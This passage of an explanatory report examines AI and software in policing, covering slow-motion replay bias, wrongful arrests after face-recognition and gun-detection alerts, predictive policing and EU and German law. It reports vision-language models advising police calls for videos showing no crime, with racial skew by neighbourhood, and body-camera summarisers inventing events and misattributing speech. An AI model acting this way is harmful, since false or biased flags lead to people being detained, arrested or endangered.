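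Chicago Booth's *Slow-Motion Video Makes Juries More Likely to Convict* reports that telling viewers how much time had really passed reduced the effect of slow motion but did not remove it. Showing the footage at both speeds also helped only partly. That second result comes from four more experiments with 2,737 people, according to the abstract reproduced in *Slow motion increases perceived intent* (Bownds, 2016).

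Later studies of football referees had mixed results. *The impact of video speed on the decision-making process of sports officials* found that referees who watched in slow motion were more likely to choose a harsher punishment, especially for high-impact tackles. Mather and Breivik (2020), in *Is the perception of intent by association football officials influenced*, then tested 80 elite English officials on 60 incidents at normal and quarter speed, and found no consistent bias. In slow motion, the officials judged yellow-card offences as less deliberate than at normal speed, but tended to judge ordinary fouls and red-card offences as more deliberate.

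Mather and Breivik also point out that the original football experiment used a single clip of one tackle. Their own sample of incidents is much better, but their participants judge physical contact for a living. It is unclear whether a control-room officer is more like them or the participants in the original experiment. The effect may depend on the viewer's training and on how serious the act looks, so operators should not assume that a slower replay is more neutral.

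The impression of extra time could decide the outcome for a defender. A shove that lasts half a second takes two seconds at quarter speed, long enough for it to look as if she considered walking away. English law makes an allowance for people who act instinctively under attack, and slow motion can hide how little time she had. It is still useful for checking whether his hand touched her arm first. Football's rules for video referees similarly recommend slow motion for facts such as the point of contact, and normal speed for judging how intense an offence was.

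Where the replay starts probably matters more than how fast it plays, because slowing down footage of the shove doesn't show any more of the man's approach.

### Asking a model whether to call the police

Developers could let a vision-language model make part of this decision. In *As an AI Language Model, "Yes I Would Recommend Calling the Police"*, Jain, Calacci and Wilson (2024) tested three models of that time on 928 videos from Amazon Ring doorbell cameras. They gave each model up to ten frames from each video and asked separately whether a crime was happening and whether someone should call the police. Human annotators had judged that 39% of the videos showed a theft or break-in and that the rest showed things like a visitor waiting at the door.

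| | Said a crime was happening, all videos | Said to call the police, videos without a crime |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.5% | 11.9% |
| Gemini 1.0 | 0% | 38.5% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 12.3% | 43.0% |

The GPT-4 figures leave out its refusals, which made up about 81% of its answers to the question about the police. In one video, a person stood at a door looking through some papers. GPT-4 answered that there was no crime but recommended calling the police because the person might be stealing post.

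Claude's advice barely distinguished videos with a crime from those without one. It recommended calling the police for about 47% of the videos with a crime and 43% of those without one, calculated from the published totals. That gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.1, where 1 means that the advice doesn't help tell whether a video shows a crime.

The models also disagreed, and Claude and GPT-4 gave different kinds of answer for 77% of the videos. All three were more likely to recommend calling the police for videos filmed at night. After allowing for the activity and other factors, GPT-4 and Gemini were less likely to do so for videos from neighbourhoods with more white residents, although the researchers had not told them where the videos came from. The person's skin tone did not make any of the models more likely to recommend calling the police.

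These models are now several generations old, so the percentages are out of date, but the gap between the two questions may persist. "Is there a crime?" is a question of fact, while the answer to "Should the police be called?" also depends on how much risk to accept, so a cautious model can answer no to the first and yes to the second. The experiment also has little to do with self-defence, because Jain and colleagues kept only videos showing one person.

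Newer systems can also write an account of what happened after the patrol arrived. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four of them on 27 public recordings, totaling 118 minutes, from British officers' body-worn cameras. These cameras record sound, so they can capture what the woman says about the man's threats. The best system overall, which combined several models including GPT-5, still attributed 27.7% of utterances to the wrong type of speaker, and the footage did not support 13.6% of the events the system reported.

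The sample is small and contains many severe and edited incidents, so the rates may not hold for ordinary police work. They could also understate the problem for defenders. The speaker labels were "officer", "member of the public" and "other", so a system that attributed the man's threat to the woman would have been marked correct. The test also scored which events happened and when, but not who did what to whom. Mustafa and Husain want every claim in such an account to include a timestamp, so that a reviewer can check it against the recording. In a defender's case, someone would also need to check who said what.

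### When police take the victim for the attacker

The best evidence of how often police confuse attackers and people defending themselves comes from domestic violence cases, because officers regularly arrive after the violence and have to decide between conflicting accounts. In the Australian state of Victoria, police name one person as the "affected family member", who needs protection, and another as the "respondent", the alleged aggressor.

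Victoria Police reviewed a sample of incidents from 2020 in which officers had named a woman as the respondent. The Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor, a public body that oversaw the state's reforms, reports in *Acknowledging the complexity of the family violence incidents police attend* that officers had misidentified 12% of these women and that another 35.2% of cases were borderline. If all the borderline cases were mistakes, the rate would be 47%. These figures are unlikely to exaggerate the problem, because the police produced them themselves. The monitor's *Misidentification is a significant issue that has enormous consequences* adds that nobody knows exactly how common such mistakes are.

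Some of the causes are procedural. Professionals told the Family Violence Reform Implementation Monitor (2021) that officers had to name an affected family member and a respondent on their report even if they were unsure. Officers also had no specific guidance on victims who use force, and interpreters were often unavailable. A woman who hit back and could not explain why in English was therefore at particular risk of being wrongly named as the respondent.

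The mistakes can also be hard to undo. A later report, covered in National Indigenous Times' *Report finds harmful police family violence practices widespread in Victoria*, documented police refusing to correct them even when shown clear evidence. Antoinette Braybrook's organisation Djirra, which supports Aboriginal women, says these women are often misidentified and that this does them devastating harm.

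Many US states require or encourage an arrest when officers have good reason to believe domestic violence has occurred. An officer who finds two injured people may arrest both, which researchers call a dual arrest. To discourage this, many states tell officers to identify the primary or predominant aggressor by considering things like earlier violence, the severity of each person's injuries and whether one of them acted in self-defence. Such a rule can reduce dual arrests without protecting victims, because an officer who arrests only one person may still arrest the victim.

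The Victorian percentages should not be applied to camera alerts, because they are shares of the women whom police had already named as aggressors, not of all people who defend themselves. Being named as a respondent is also not the same as being arrested. Domestic violence often follows a pattern over months or years that an officer can ask about, while the two people on a platform may never have met.

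The causes apply to camera alerts much better than the rates do. Officers who answer an alert also arrive late, find a victim who has used force, and may have to fill in a form with one space for a suspect. An alert adds a risk that most domestic calls do not have, because software or an operator may have labelled one person the attacker before the officers set off. Footage can also help the victim, since it may show the first attack, whereas in a private home there is usually no recording.

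### What police need for a stop or an arrest

The law sets a threshold for each step, and the thresholds are lower than those a court applies at trial.

| | To stop or check someone | To arrest someone |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Reasonable suspicion of a crime, based on specific facts | Probable cause to believe the person committed a crime |
| England and Wales | For most searches, reasonable grounds to suspect that the person has a weapon, stolen goods or another prohibited item | Reasonable grounds to suspect an offence, and to believe that an arrest is necessary |
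| Germany | For an identity check of a suspect, facts that point to an offence | To hold someone for a judge, usually strong suspicion and a ground such as the risk of flight |

Police in England can ask anyone a question, but the person can usually walk away. American officers need a reasonable suspicion that someone is armed and dangerous before they pat the person down for weapons. German law lets anyone hold a person caught committing a crime if that person might flee or their identity is unclear. German police can also check a witness's identity if an investigation requires it.

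An alert alone from the thirty-camera station in the earlier example would be weak grounds for a stop or an arrest, because only about one in 145 alerts was real at the medium threshold. American courts do not put a percentage on reasonable suspicion, but they have rejected stronger evidence. In *Florida v. J.L.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that an anonymous tip that a man in a plaid shirt at a bus stop had a gun did not justify searching him, even though he was there and had a gun.

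An alert's big advantage over an anonymous tip is that someone can watch the footage. An operator who sees the woman shove the man has a specific fact that suggests an assault, and that would often be enough for a stop. The suspicion then comes mainly from the video, not the score. British police apply a similar principle to face recognition. Computer Weekly notes that officers there still need reasonable suspicion after an alert.

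The patrol also has to receive enough of this information. In England, the House of Lords held in *O'Hara* (1996) that the officer making an arrest must personally suspect the person. That suspicion can rest on what colleagues have said, but a bare order to make the arrest is not enough. In the United States, officers can stop someone based on a colleague's bulletin if that colleague had reasonable suspicion. A message saying only "detain the woman in the grey coat" might therefore be enough for a stop in New York if the operator had reasonable suspicion, but would be a poor basis for an arrest in London.

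At Kottbusser Tor the operator doesn't need any of this, because the square is in a zone where knives and weapons are banned, and Schwarzbeck writes that the police can check people there without suspicion. The officer at the screen can order a precautionary check without having recognised a crime. In England, a senior officer can similarly authorise searches without suspicion in a particular area for a limited time when serious violence is likely.

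This means that no one has to give a reason for choosing the woman. Schwarzbeck also warns that such checks can escalate and end with a charge of resisting the police. Someone who has just fought off a stranger may react badly when two more people take hold of her. She could then be charged for what she did to the officers, even if everyone later agreed that shoving the stranger was lawful.

**How self-defence affects an arrest.** Officers do not have to decide at the scene whether a woman acted in self-defence. In England, reasonable suspicion is a low threshold, and her claim that she was defending herself does not automatically remove it. The second condition, that the arrest is necessary, may protect her better. If she gives her name, stays at the scene and agrees to an interview, the officers may have no need to arrest her. In Germany, a court can keep someone in custody only on a strong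 suspicion of a punishable offence, so good evidence of self-defence weighs against custody from the start.

In the United States, probable cause does not require guilt to be more likely than innocence, and an officer can often make an arrest without resolving every possible defence. But some states, including Florida and Kentucky, bar police from arresting someone for using force in self-defence unless they find probable cause that the force was unlawful. To arrest her there, officers would need evidence both that she shoved him and that she had no right to.

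Such a rule helps a defender only if the officers know about the signs of self-defence. They may well find probable cause if the clip begins with her hands on the man's chest, she is holding a bottle, and he says she attacked him. Footage of him following her down the stairs and blocking her way could change that finding. The rule gives police a reason to look for this footage before they arrest her, not only when they prepare the case for court.

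### Two messages about the same shove

Suppose the control room sends the patrol one of these messages:

- "Suspect is a woman in a grey coat. Assault on a man, armed with a bottle."
- "Fight between a woman in a grey coat and a man in a dark jacket. She pushed him and is now holding a bottle. We can't see how it started."

Both messages mention the bottle, which the officers need to know about for their own safety. The longer message takes only a few seconds more to read out, and it gives them a reason to separate the two people, speak to both and keep the man from leaving. With the shorter one, they might detain the woman, treat the man as the victim and let him go, losing their best chance of finding out who he was.

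No experiment described here has compared messages like these in the field, but the Towson results suggest that using the word "suspect" in an alert is risky. But officers who receive a neutral message may detain both people for longer because they do not know whom to suspect.

The alert's wording can also matter after the stop. Rouse, in the *Denver Law Review*, uses the term "witness-washing" for cases in which police build an algorithm's result into a human decision and then present the decision as purely human. If the software labeled the woman a "suspect" but police report only that an operator saw her commit an assault, her lawyer would have no reason to ask about the label. Police could avoid this by saving the original alert, including its wording and score, with the clip.

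Earlier footage could help even more than careful wording. The operator could send the patrol at once and, while it is on its way, watch the half-minute before the alert at normal speed, including the view from the stairs. A second message might then reach the officers before they get to the platform: "The man followed her down the stairs and blocked her way. She backed off twice before she pushed him."

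## What has happened to people wrongly flagged by policing software

There appears to be no public case in which a behaviour alert led police to stop, arrest or charge someone for defending themselves. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because such a case would be very hard to find.

Few police forces use behaviour detection, and officers have only recently begun to act on its alerts. Daniel Lawrence, a police technology researcher at the CNA Center for Justice Research and Innovation in the United States, told AlgorithmWatch that he had not yet heard of a system that detects a fight breaking out. Forces that use behaviour detection, such as those in Mannheim and Hamburg, have kept poor records of its alerts, and an arrest report might name only the officer who saw a shove on the screen.

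An American bank fraud case shows how police paperwork can omit the use of face recognition software. Yu and Wessler, of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), write that someone on an email list for police and private investigators ran a picture of the suspect through a face recognition program, which returned the name of Kimberlee Williams, a grandmother in Oklahoma. A bank investigator told police in one Maryland county that "facial recognition software" had identified her, but told police in two other counties only that the suspect had been "recognized" as Williams. Police then didn't mention the software when they asked a court for a warrant.

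Police do not record every mistake. In Reno, Nevada, a detective concluded that a colleague had wrongly jailed a man after a false face match. She later testified that she was ordered not to write a report about it, according to court records described in the AI Incident Database.

Someone who acted in self-defence would also find it harder to prove the mistake. Williams's social media posts showed that she was in Oklahoma when someone else was withdrawing money in Maryland. The woman on the platform has no alibi, because she was there and she did push the man. Her file will look like any other self-defence case if a jury acquits her, and the alert will look correct if she pleads guilty to avoid a trial.

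The closest evidence comes from software that detects guns, matches faces or forecasts crime. These systems make different mistakes from a violence detector, but they also depend on a person to check the output before police act on it.

### The Kenwood High School alert

On 20 October 2025, Taki Allen and some friends were waiting for a lift home after football practice at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. They were at the picnic tables in front of the school, according to *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026). Allen had been eating Doritos.

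The school's cameras were connected to software from Omnilert, a Virginia company, that looks for objects resembling firearms. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that Omnilert's own staff review any alert that passes a set threshold before they send it to the school system. A joint statement from the police and Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) gives the times of what happened next:

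- **7:04 p.m.** Omnilert sent an alert for review.
- **7:05 to 7:06 p.m.** Two school safety managers and a school safety facilitator from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17 p.m.** The principal reported the alert to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct because it was after school hours.
- **7:23 p.m.** The first officer arrived, in response to a report of "a suspicious person with a weapon".

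The human check worked and took about two minutes. The failure was that the principal then acted on an alert the safety team had already cancelled. Principals received alerts only for information and were supposed to deal directly with the central safety office.

Maryland's inspector general for education investigated how this happened. According to the local news outlet The Banner, the investigation found that 15 people had received the notification, ten of them in the police department. The principal opened it through a text message, paused the video and enlarged the image. Investigators noted that someone zooming in on a phone could easily overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal noticed that text only after police had cleared the school grounds.

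The officers also received a more certain description than the software had given. The software had flagged a possible gun, but the officers received a report of a person with a weapon, and they arrived with guns drawn.

Allen told The Banner that officers pointed their guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him. They found the empty bag in his pocket. In an interview quoted by KVIA, he said he first wondered whether he was about to die. In November 2026, Allen and three other pupils sued Omnilert, the county, school officials and police officers. The pupils allege that police made them kneel, then handcuffed and searched them.

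An Omnilert spokesperson said the lighting on the bag, along with other problems with the image, had made it look like a gun, but the inspector said the software had reacted to the position, angle and movement of Allen's hand. He was holding something near his hip that stuck out slightly beyond his fingers, as a frightened person walking home might hold a key ready.

Omnilert and the school system said the software had worked as intended. That fairly describes the first two minutes, since the system is meant to send doubtful images to people who can reject them. The county police defended their officers' actions and released body-camera footage that shows officers questioning the alert, according to WMAR's *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*.

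The school system retrained its administrators and police partners that November. A few weeks after the Kenwood incident, another Omnilert alert brought police to nearby Parkville High School, as WMAR's *AI gun detection system prompts false alarm at Baltimore County high school* reports. Staff and pupils moved elsewhere while officers searched the building and found no weapon.

Staff in the county have received thousands of alerts since 2023, and fewer than 1% required a call to the police, so reviewers must have stopped nearly all the false ones. They could do this because the pictures showed no gun. A clip of the woman on the platform would be harder to dismiss because it would show a real shove.

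### Arrests after face recognition matches

ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026) counted 15 people known to have been wrongly arrested in the United States after a false face match, as of June 2026. Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* counted at least nine in March. Two more cases have become public since June, and would raise the ACLU's total to 17 if it did not already include them. In one, police in Kentucky arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio for cheque fraud in 2024, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). The other involves a father in Jacksonville, Florida, whom reporters call Nick.

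These totals cannot be turned into an error rate because there is no public count of all arrests that began with a match. They also leave out anyone whose case never reached a reporter or a lawyer.

**Angela Lipps.** In July 2025, US Marshals arrested Lipps, 50, in Tennessee on a warrant obtained by police in Fargo, North Dakota. She was babysitting four young children when they arrested her at gunpoint, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake*. She spent more than five months in jail, according to Policing Insight. She alleges that police treated the facial recognition match as sufficient grounds for an arrest without any supporting evidence (McConvey, 2026, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*).

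Investigators in Jacksonville, Florida, were looking for a car thief and had surveillance video from a supermarket. Prosecutors cited a face match that pointed to **Jalil Richardson**, who lived in North Carolina. Richardson said nobody had checked whether he was even in Florida, according to Action News Jax's *Man wrongfully jailed; prosecutors cite facial recognition match before dropping case* (2026). He spent more than 50 days in jail, or three months by the ACLU's account. Prosecutors dropped the charges after he produced time sheets showing he was at work in North Carolina when the car was stolen. According to Common Dreams, the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that face recognition is "just one tool in a large toolbox for investigators".

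Police often say they had more evidence than a facial recognition match. Biometric Update reports that two witnesses also picked out the photograph of Robert Dillon, whom police arrested in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, said he would throw out any officer who brought him only a face match as grounds for an arrest.

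But the software had influenced the witnesses' evidence. A face recognition program searches a database for people who resemble the suspect, so even its wrong matches tend to look like the suspect. Police then put the lookalike's photograph in a line-up with those of people who resemble the suspect less, and the witness naturally chooses the lookalike. Yu and Wessler count at least seven wrongful arrests that followed such line-ups.

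Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. In ACLU's *First Amended Complaint* (2026), his lawyers say that the program had used grainy footage and only included him in a list of possible matches, but the officer treated this as a near-certain identification. They also say that police did not tell the court that a restaurant employee had described the suspect as a regular customer, or that a search of number-plate cameras had found no trace of Dillon's car nearby.

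A violence detector could produce the same false agreement between software and operator, because it selects the clips that look most like an assault.

Police arrested some people despite obvious differences between them and the suspect. Michael Oliver had tattoos covering both arms, unlike the man in the picture. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller and 70 pounds heavier than the suspect. In Reno, police arrested the truck driver Jason Killinger after a casino's system reported a "100% match", according to IBTimes UK's *Innocent Man Sues City After AI Misidentification Leads to Arrest*.

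Stricter rules can change how police use facial recognition. After three wrongful arrests, Detroit barred officers from seeking a warrant based only on a face match and a photo line-up. Searches there have fallen by 91% since 2023, according to the OECD's *Detroit Police Facial Recognition Misidentifications Lead to Lawsuits and Policy Changes* (2026). Fewer searches give police fewer chances to arrest the wrong person, but the figure does not measure whether each remaining search is more reliable.

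### Chicago, Pasco County and Plainfield

Older predictive policing programmes have a longer record, and researchers and reporters have measured some of their results.

The first version of the Chicago police's Strategic Subject List, in 2013, named the 426 people they considered most likely to be involved in a shooting. Saunders, Hunt and Hollywood evaluated it in 2016 for the RAND Corporation, a research organisation. Only three of the 405 people killed in the city over about a year were on the list, but that still means people on it were roughly 47 times as likely to be killed as the average resident.

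The researchers also compared people on the list with similar people who were not on it. Those on the list were no less likely to be shot or killed, but they were more likely to be arrested for a shooting. The researchers suggested that officers had used the list to find suspects. The police replied that they had since replaced the version that RAND tested.

Later versions of Chicago's list raised a person's score if they had been the victim of a shooting or an assault, which makes sense for predicting who will be shot next. Arrests also raised the score, even without a conviction, so a wrongful arrest for self-defence could have made someone look more dangerous. The city stopped using the list in November 2019, and its inspector general criticised the list's reliance on arrests in a report two months later.

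One man on the list, Robert McDaniel, told Matt Stroud of The Verge in 2021 that police had come to his home in 2013 to warn him that he might shoot someone or be shot. Neighbours saw the visit and suspected he was an informer. He was later shot on two occasions, and he blames the list. His account cannot prove that the list was the cause, but it shows how a warning meant to protect someone could endanger them.

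From 2011, the sheriff's office in Pasco County, Florida, used police records to list people it thought likely to offend, and sent deputies to visit them. In 2020, Kathleen McGrory and Neil Bedi reported in the Tampa Bay Times that deputies had monitored nearly 1,000 people in five years. Deputies went to one 15-year-old boy's home at least 21 times between September 2019 and January 2020. They also fined families for things like uncut grass and missing house numbers.

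A person's score could rise if they appeared in five or more police reports, even as a witness or victim. Someone who repeatedly called the police about a violent partner might therefore have moved up the list.

The sheriff's office credited the programme with reducing burglary. McGrory and Bedi found that property crime had fallen by a similar amount in the largest nearby jurisdictions, while violent crime had risen only in Pasco. The sheriff's office ended the programme and acknowledged constitutional violations when it settled a lawsuit in 2024.

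PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, forecast where crimes would happen. In 2023, Aaron Sankin and Surya Mattu of The Markup compared 23,631 of its 2018 predictions for Plainfield, New Jersey, with crimes reported to the police. Fewer than 100 predictions matched a reported crime in type, place and time, a hit rate below 0.5%. The rate for robbery and aggravated assault was 0.6%.

Crime is rare in any one small square on any one day, so a low hit rate does not by itself prove that the software was useless. A fair test compares its squares with squares chosen by other means. Mohler and colleagues, who included founders of PredPol, did this in a 2015 study of Los Angeles and an English county. Their algorithm predicted 1.4 to 2.2 times as much crime as the police analysts did. But a Plainfield police captain told The Markup that his officers had hardly used the predictions. Los Angeles dropped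 PredPol in 2020, and the company closed at the end of 2023.

These programmes are most relevant to people who defend themselves because two of them counted having been a victim towards a score that police could read as a sign of danger.

### British plans in 2026

Britain is expanding both face recognition and crime prediction. Open Rights Group's *Safety Not Surveillance* reports that in January 2026 the Home Office announced £115 million for PoliceAI, a programme to spread AI tools across all 43 police forces in England and Wales. The tools the campaign group lists range from administrative software to risk scores and live face recognition. Administrative software may save officers time without flagging anyone, so the total does not show how much will go to prediction.

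In August 2025 the government also announced plans for an interactive map of England and Wales that would forecast where crimes such as knife attacks are likely to happen, to be ready by 2030. The Ministry of Justice has separately studied whether it can use the records of people with convictions to predict who is most likely to kill, and described the work as research only.

London's first permanent face recognition cameras began operating in Croydon in October 2025. INCLO, an international network of civil liberties groups, notes that children as young as 12 have been on police watchlists. A public consultation on a legal framework for the technology ran until February 2026.

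A watchlist could also prolong the error of flagging the wrong person. If police added the woman on the platform to a watchlist after she had left the scene, a camera could lead officers to her weeks later, and the force could count her arrest as a success.

### What it cost the people flagged

| Person flagged | Time held | Other reported harm |
|---|---|---|
| Taki Allen | Handcuffed and released | Therapy; avoids the benches where police stopped him |
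| Robert Dillon | One night | Borrowed money and pledged his truck for bail; lost income |
| Porcha Woodruff | 10 hours | Eight months pregnant when police arrested her |
| Jalil Richardson | More than 50 days | Lost his job, his home and custody of his children |
| Angela Lipps | More than five months | Arrested at gunpoint in front of children |
| Kimberlee Williams | Six months | Lost her job; left to find her own way home across the country |

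Detroit police arrested Woodruff for a carjacking as she was getting children ready for school (Insurance Journal, *Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Against Detroit Officer in Facial Recognition Arrest*, 2025).

The worst mistakes are more likely to become public, so these cases probably overstate the harm from a typical false flag. Someone whom police question for five minutes and then release will seldom sue or call a newspaper. But the table shows that people can be seriously harmed without being convicted, since prosecutors dropped all the charges they had brought against the people in it.

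**Injury.** Police drew guns on both Allen and Lipps. Killinger alleges hours of detention, physical restraint and lasting harm. Police could have shot Allen if he had suddenly reached for his pocket. Someone who acted in self-defence and is still holding a bottle when officers arrive would face a similar risk.

A deputy arrested Nick, a Jacksonville father, for soliciting a child online, a crime he did not commit. *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom* (Payne, 2026) reports that the arrest cost him $45,000. *She fumbled child-sex sting, but isn't on list of unreliable cops* (Webster-Bass, 2026) reports that the deputy jumped to a conclusion from face recognition instead of investigating fully. A self-defence case could cost more, because the accused may have to argue about every second of a fight, whereas Nick could show that he was the wrong man.

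A judge ordered officials to expunge Nick's case, but a police report survived. Dillon's arrest record is gone, yet his police photograph is still online and people in his community still ask him about the case. The record of someone arrested after defending herself could be even worse, because "arrested for assault" would be accurate and an employer might not read any further.

Nobody appears to have measured whether a false alert makes people less willing to defend themselves or call the police. Williams worries that she could come to police attention again without knowing it, and someone with that worry might hesitate to call them.

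Research gives conflicting results on whether other kinds of police error discourage emergency calls. Desmond, Papachristos and Kirk estimated in 2016 that people in Milwaukee made about 22,000 fewer emergency calls in the year after news broke that police had beaten Frank Jude, an unarmed Black man. The fall was largest in Black neighbourhoods. Michael Zoorob reanalysed the data in 2020 and found the result was not robust. A false alert usually gets far less publicity than that beating, so any effect would probably be limited to the person flagged and those who know them.

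### Who gets flagged

Most of the Americans known to have been wrongly arrested after a face match are Black, according to Yu and Wessler, though the more recent cases include white people such as Dillon and Kimberlee Williams. The software may be part of the cause. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest based on false FRT match sparks lawsuit from Florida man* notes that most algorithms have shown bias in NIST tests, but that the best now show very small differences between groups.

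Better software would not remove the whole disparity. If police search for Black suspects more often, or hold more photographs of Black people, the software will falsely match Black people more often even if it is equally accurate for everyone.

It is hard to tell from the Baltimore County case alone whether Omnilert's software is biased. The inspector general concluded that it showed no bias because it does not consider race or gender and focuses on a moving object. But software that is never told a person's race can still make more mistakes about darker hands or in poorly lit places, and only error rates for different groups would show whether it does. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen, who is Black, and his teammates had been white.

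Place-based software directs police attention to particular neighbourhoods. In 2021 reporters from The Markup and Gizmodo analysed millions of PredPol predictions for 38 American jurisdictions. The software forecast fewer crimes in areas with more white residents and more in areas with more Black and Latino residents. Some of those areas may have had more crime, but police records also depend on where officers patrol and who reports crimes. Chicago's Strategic Subject List, which scored individuals, gave a score to more than half of the city's young Black men.

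Cameras could repeat this pattern even with unbiased software. Mannheim's police chose to monitor places with a lot of street crime, and Berlin's began at Kottbusser Tor. Fighting off an attacker in one of these places may trigger an alert that the same act on a quiet suburban street would not. The cameras could also bring the victim help sooner, so people in these places have the most to gain from accurate alerts as well as the most to lose from mistakes.

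### Crimes solved and weapons found

Supporters of these systems point to the people they catch. London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests through live face recognition in the year to September 2025, with ten false alerts among more than three million faces scanned. If each arrest followed a correct alert, at most about 1% of the alerts were wrong, which is very good. Eight of the ten false alerts were about Black people, though ten is too few to show how large the racial difference is.

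This record is hard to apply to violence alerts because an officer responding to a shove has no watchlist showing who the police want and why.

Gun detection has also had successes. *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?* (Carder, 2026) cites a school district whose system identified six real firearms. Finding one gun before a shooting could justify many false alerts, but far fewer of the kind that end with police pointing guns at pupils.

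Policing Insight reports that some police agencies think acting on an imperfect signal is better than missing a serious threat. Medicine makes a similar trade-off when it screens for infections, but doctors examine the patient before deciding on treatment, and professional standards and ethics reviews govern the process. With policing software, vendors or agencies often set the alert threshold without telling the public. At Kenwood, the equivalent check took two minutes and gave the right answer, but armed officers still arrived 17 minutes later.

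## What the law permits and what redress it gives

In most of the face recognition cases, software matched a picture to the wrong person, and lawmakers have written many of their strictest rules for that kind of mistake. A violence detector doesn't identify anyone, so the woman on the platform would have to rely on a mixture of AI rules, police laws and ordinary criminal procedure, most of which barely cover behaviour alerts.

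### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act bans some uses of AI, imposes duties on others that it classes as high-risk, and leaves most uses alone.

The ban closest to this subject, Article 5(1)(d), covers AI for making "risk assessments of natural persons" (humans, not companies) to "assess or predict the risk of a natural person committing a criminal offence". It applies only if the assessment is "based solely on the profiling of a natural person" or on "assessing their personality traits and characteristics". It exempts AI that supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in a crime, if that assessment is "already based on objective and verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity".

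An alert about a shove probably falls outside the ban because it reports something that is already happening. Markus Müller, who leads the Mannheim and Hamburg software projects, told a Berlin parliamentary committee in June 2026 that his system cannot prevent the first punch and can only recognise it and perhaps help stop the fight from getting worse. The hearing transcript is the Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin's *Wortprotokoll InnSichO 19/73* (2026).

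Software that really anticipated violence would come closer to falling under the ban. EU law defines profiling as the automated use of personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their behaviour or movements. A risk score based on how a man walks behind a woman could fit that definition. But the European Commission's guidelines place a similar case outside the ban, quoted in the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. In that example, software classifies dangerous behaviour in a crowd as a sign that someone is about to commit a crime, and a human meaningfully assesses the result.

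That example stretches the exception, which covers software that supports an assessment "already based" on facts. An operator who had noticed nothing before the alert has made no such assessment. *Prohibited practices*, a page by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, describes the guidelines as non-binding, so a court could take a stricter view.

**High-risk systems.** Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses, which include police software that profiles people while detecting or investigating crimes. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, also give examples of police software that would generally not be high-risk. One example, which fits the German systems fairly well, is software that detects raised arms or a fighting stance without identifying anyone.

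A vendor's claims about its product could change how the product is classified. The draft treats software that recognises anger or aggressiveness as emotion recognition, which is high-risk. The Act's definition of emotion recognition also covers inferring people's intentions from biometric data. A product sold as a detector of "aggressive intent" could therefore be subject to duties that would not apply if the same analysis of joint angles were sold as a detector of "raised arms".

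Labelling people as attackers or defenders might have a similar effect. The alert "aggressor: woman in grey coat" evaluates a person, so it is closer to profiling than "fight on camera 12", which describes an event. A vendor who tried to tell defenders from attackers could therefore take on legal duties that a vendor who ignored the problem would avoid.

According to the draft, a system's classification depends on what it is for, so having a human check the alerts does not change it. Berlin's police expect their system to count as low-risk for a different reason, namely that Berlin's law rules out face recognition, and under the draft they may well be right. But the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a system that avoids the ban through the exception is automatically high-risk, so the police could not rely on that exception and still call their system low-risk.

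If a behaviour detector did count as high-risk, the Act would require several things that could help a defender:

- The provider would have to test the software, state how accurate it is and examine the training data for bias.
- The system would have to log events automatically, and the police would have to keep those logs for at least six months.
- The police would have to assign trained people to oversee it and assess its effect on fundamental rights before using it.
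- Someone facing a decision with legal or similarly serious effects could ask for an explanation of the system's role in it.

These duties were due to start in August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed them.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The ban on predicting offences solely from profiling or personality |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk uses listed in Annex III |
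| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems that public authorities use |

Systems already running in December 2027 get the later date unless their design changes significantly. The cameras in Mannheim and Berlin could therefore run for almost four more years without these duties, even if a court ruled them high-risk. Annex III's policing entries cover only the police and those acting on their behalf, so a shopping centre's own guards would usually not be covered. The entry on emotion recognition has no such limit.

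### The German police laws

Each German state has its own police law, and the three states with behaviour detection on public squares have taken different routes.

Baden-Württemberg's law, which covers Mannheim, allows automatic analysis only for patterns of behaviour that point to a crime, but it does not list those patterns. Hamburg has since allowed its police to train software on footage of real passers-by. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the Hamburg test, told the Berlin hearing that anyone who uses Hansaplatz may now have their image used as training material. Sitting with dangling legs apparently caused unwanted alarms there.

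Berlin's law has the clearest limits. It bars the police from letting an automated analysis trigger official action by itself, identifying people remotely using biometrics, or using the recordings to test or train software for this. A human must therefore decide whether to send a patrol, but the law does not require that person to look at what happened before the alert.

Despite the limit on identification, police can extract a face from the ordinary video after an alert and compare it with data from the internet, Schwarzbeck (2026) writes in *Harte Kritik an der KI-Überwachung*. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the hearing that stick figures are not anonymous, because time stamps link them to the original video and the figures can reveal a person's gait.

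Felix Ruppert, a criminal law scholar in Munich, objects that the law does not define which behaviour sets off an alarm, and the Berlin police will not name the patterns.

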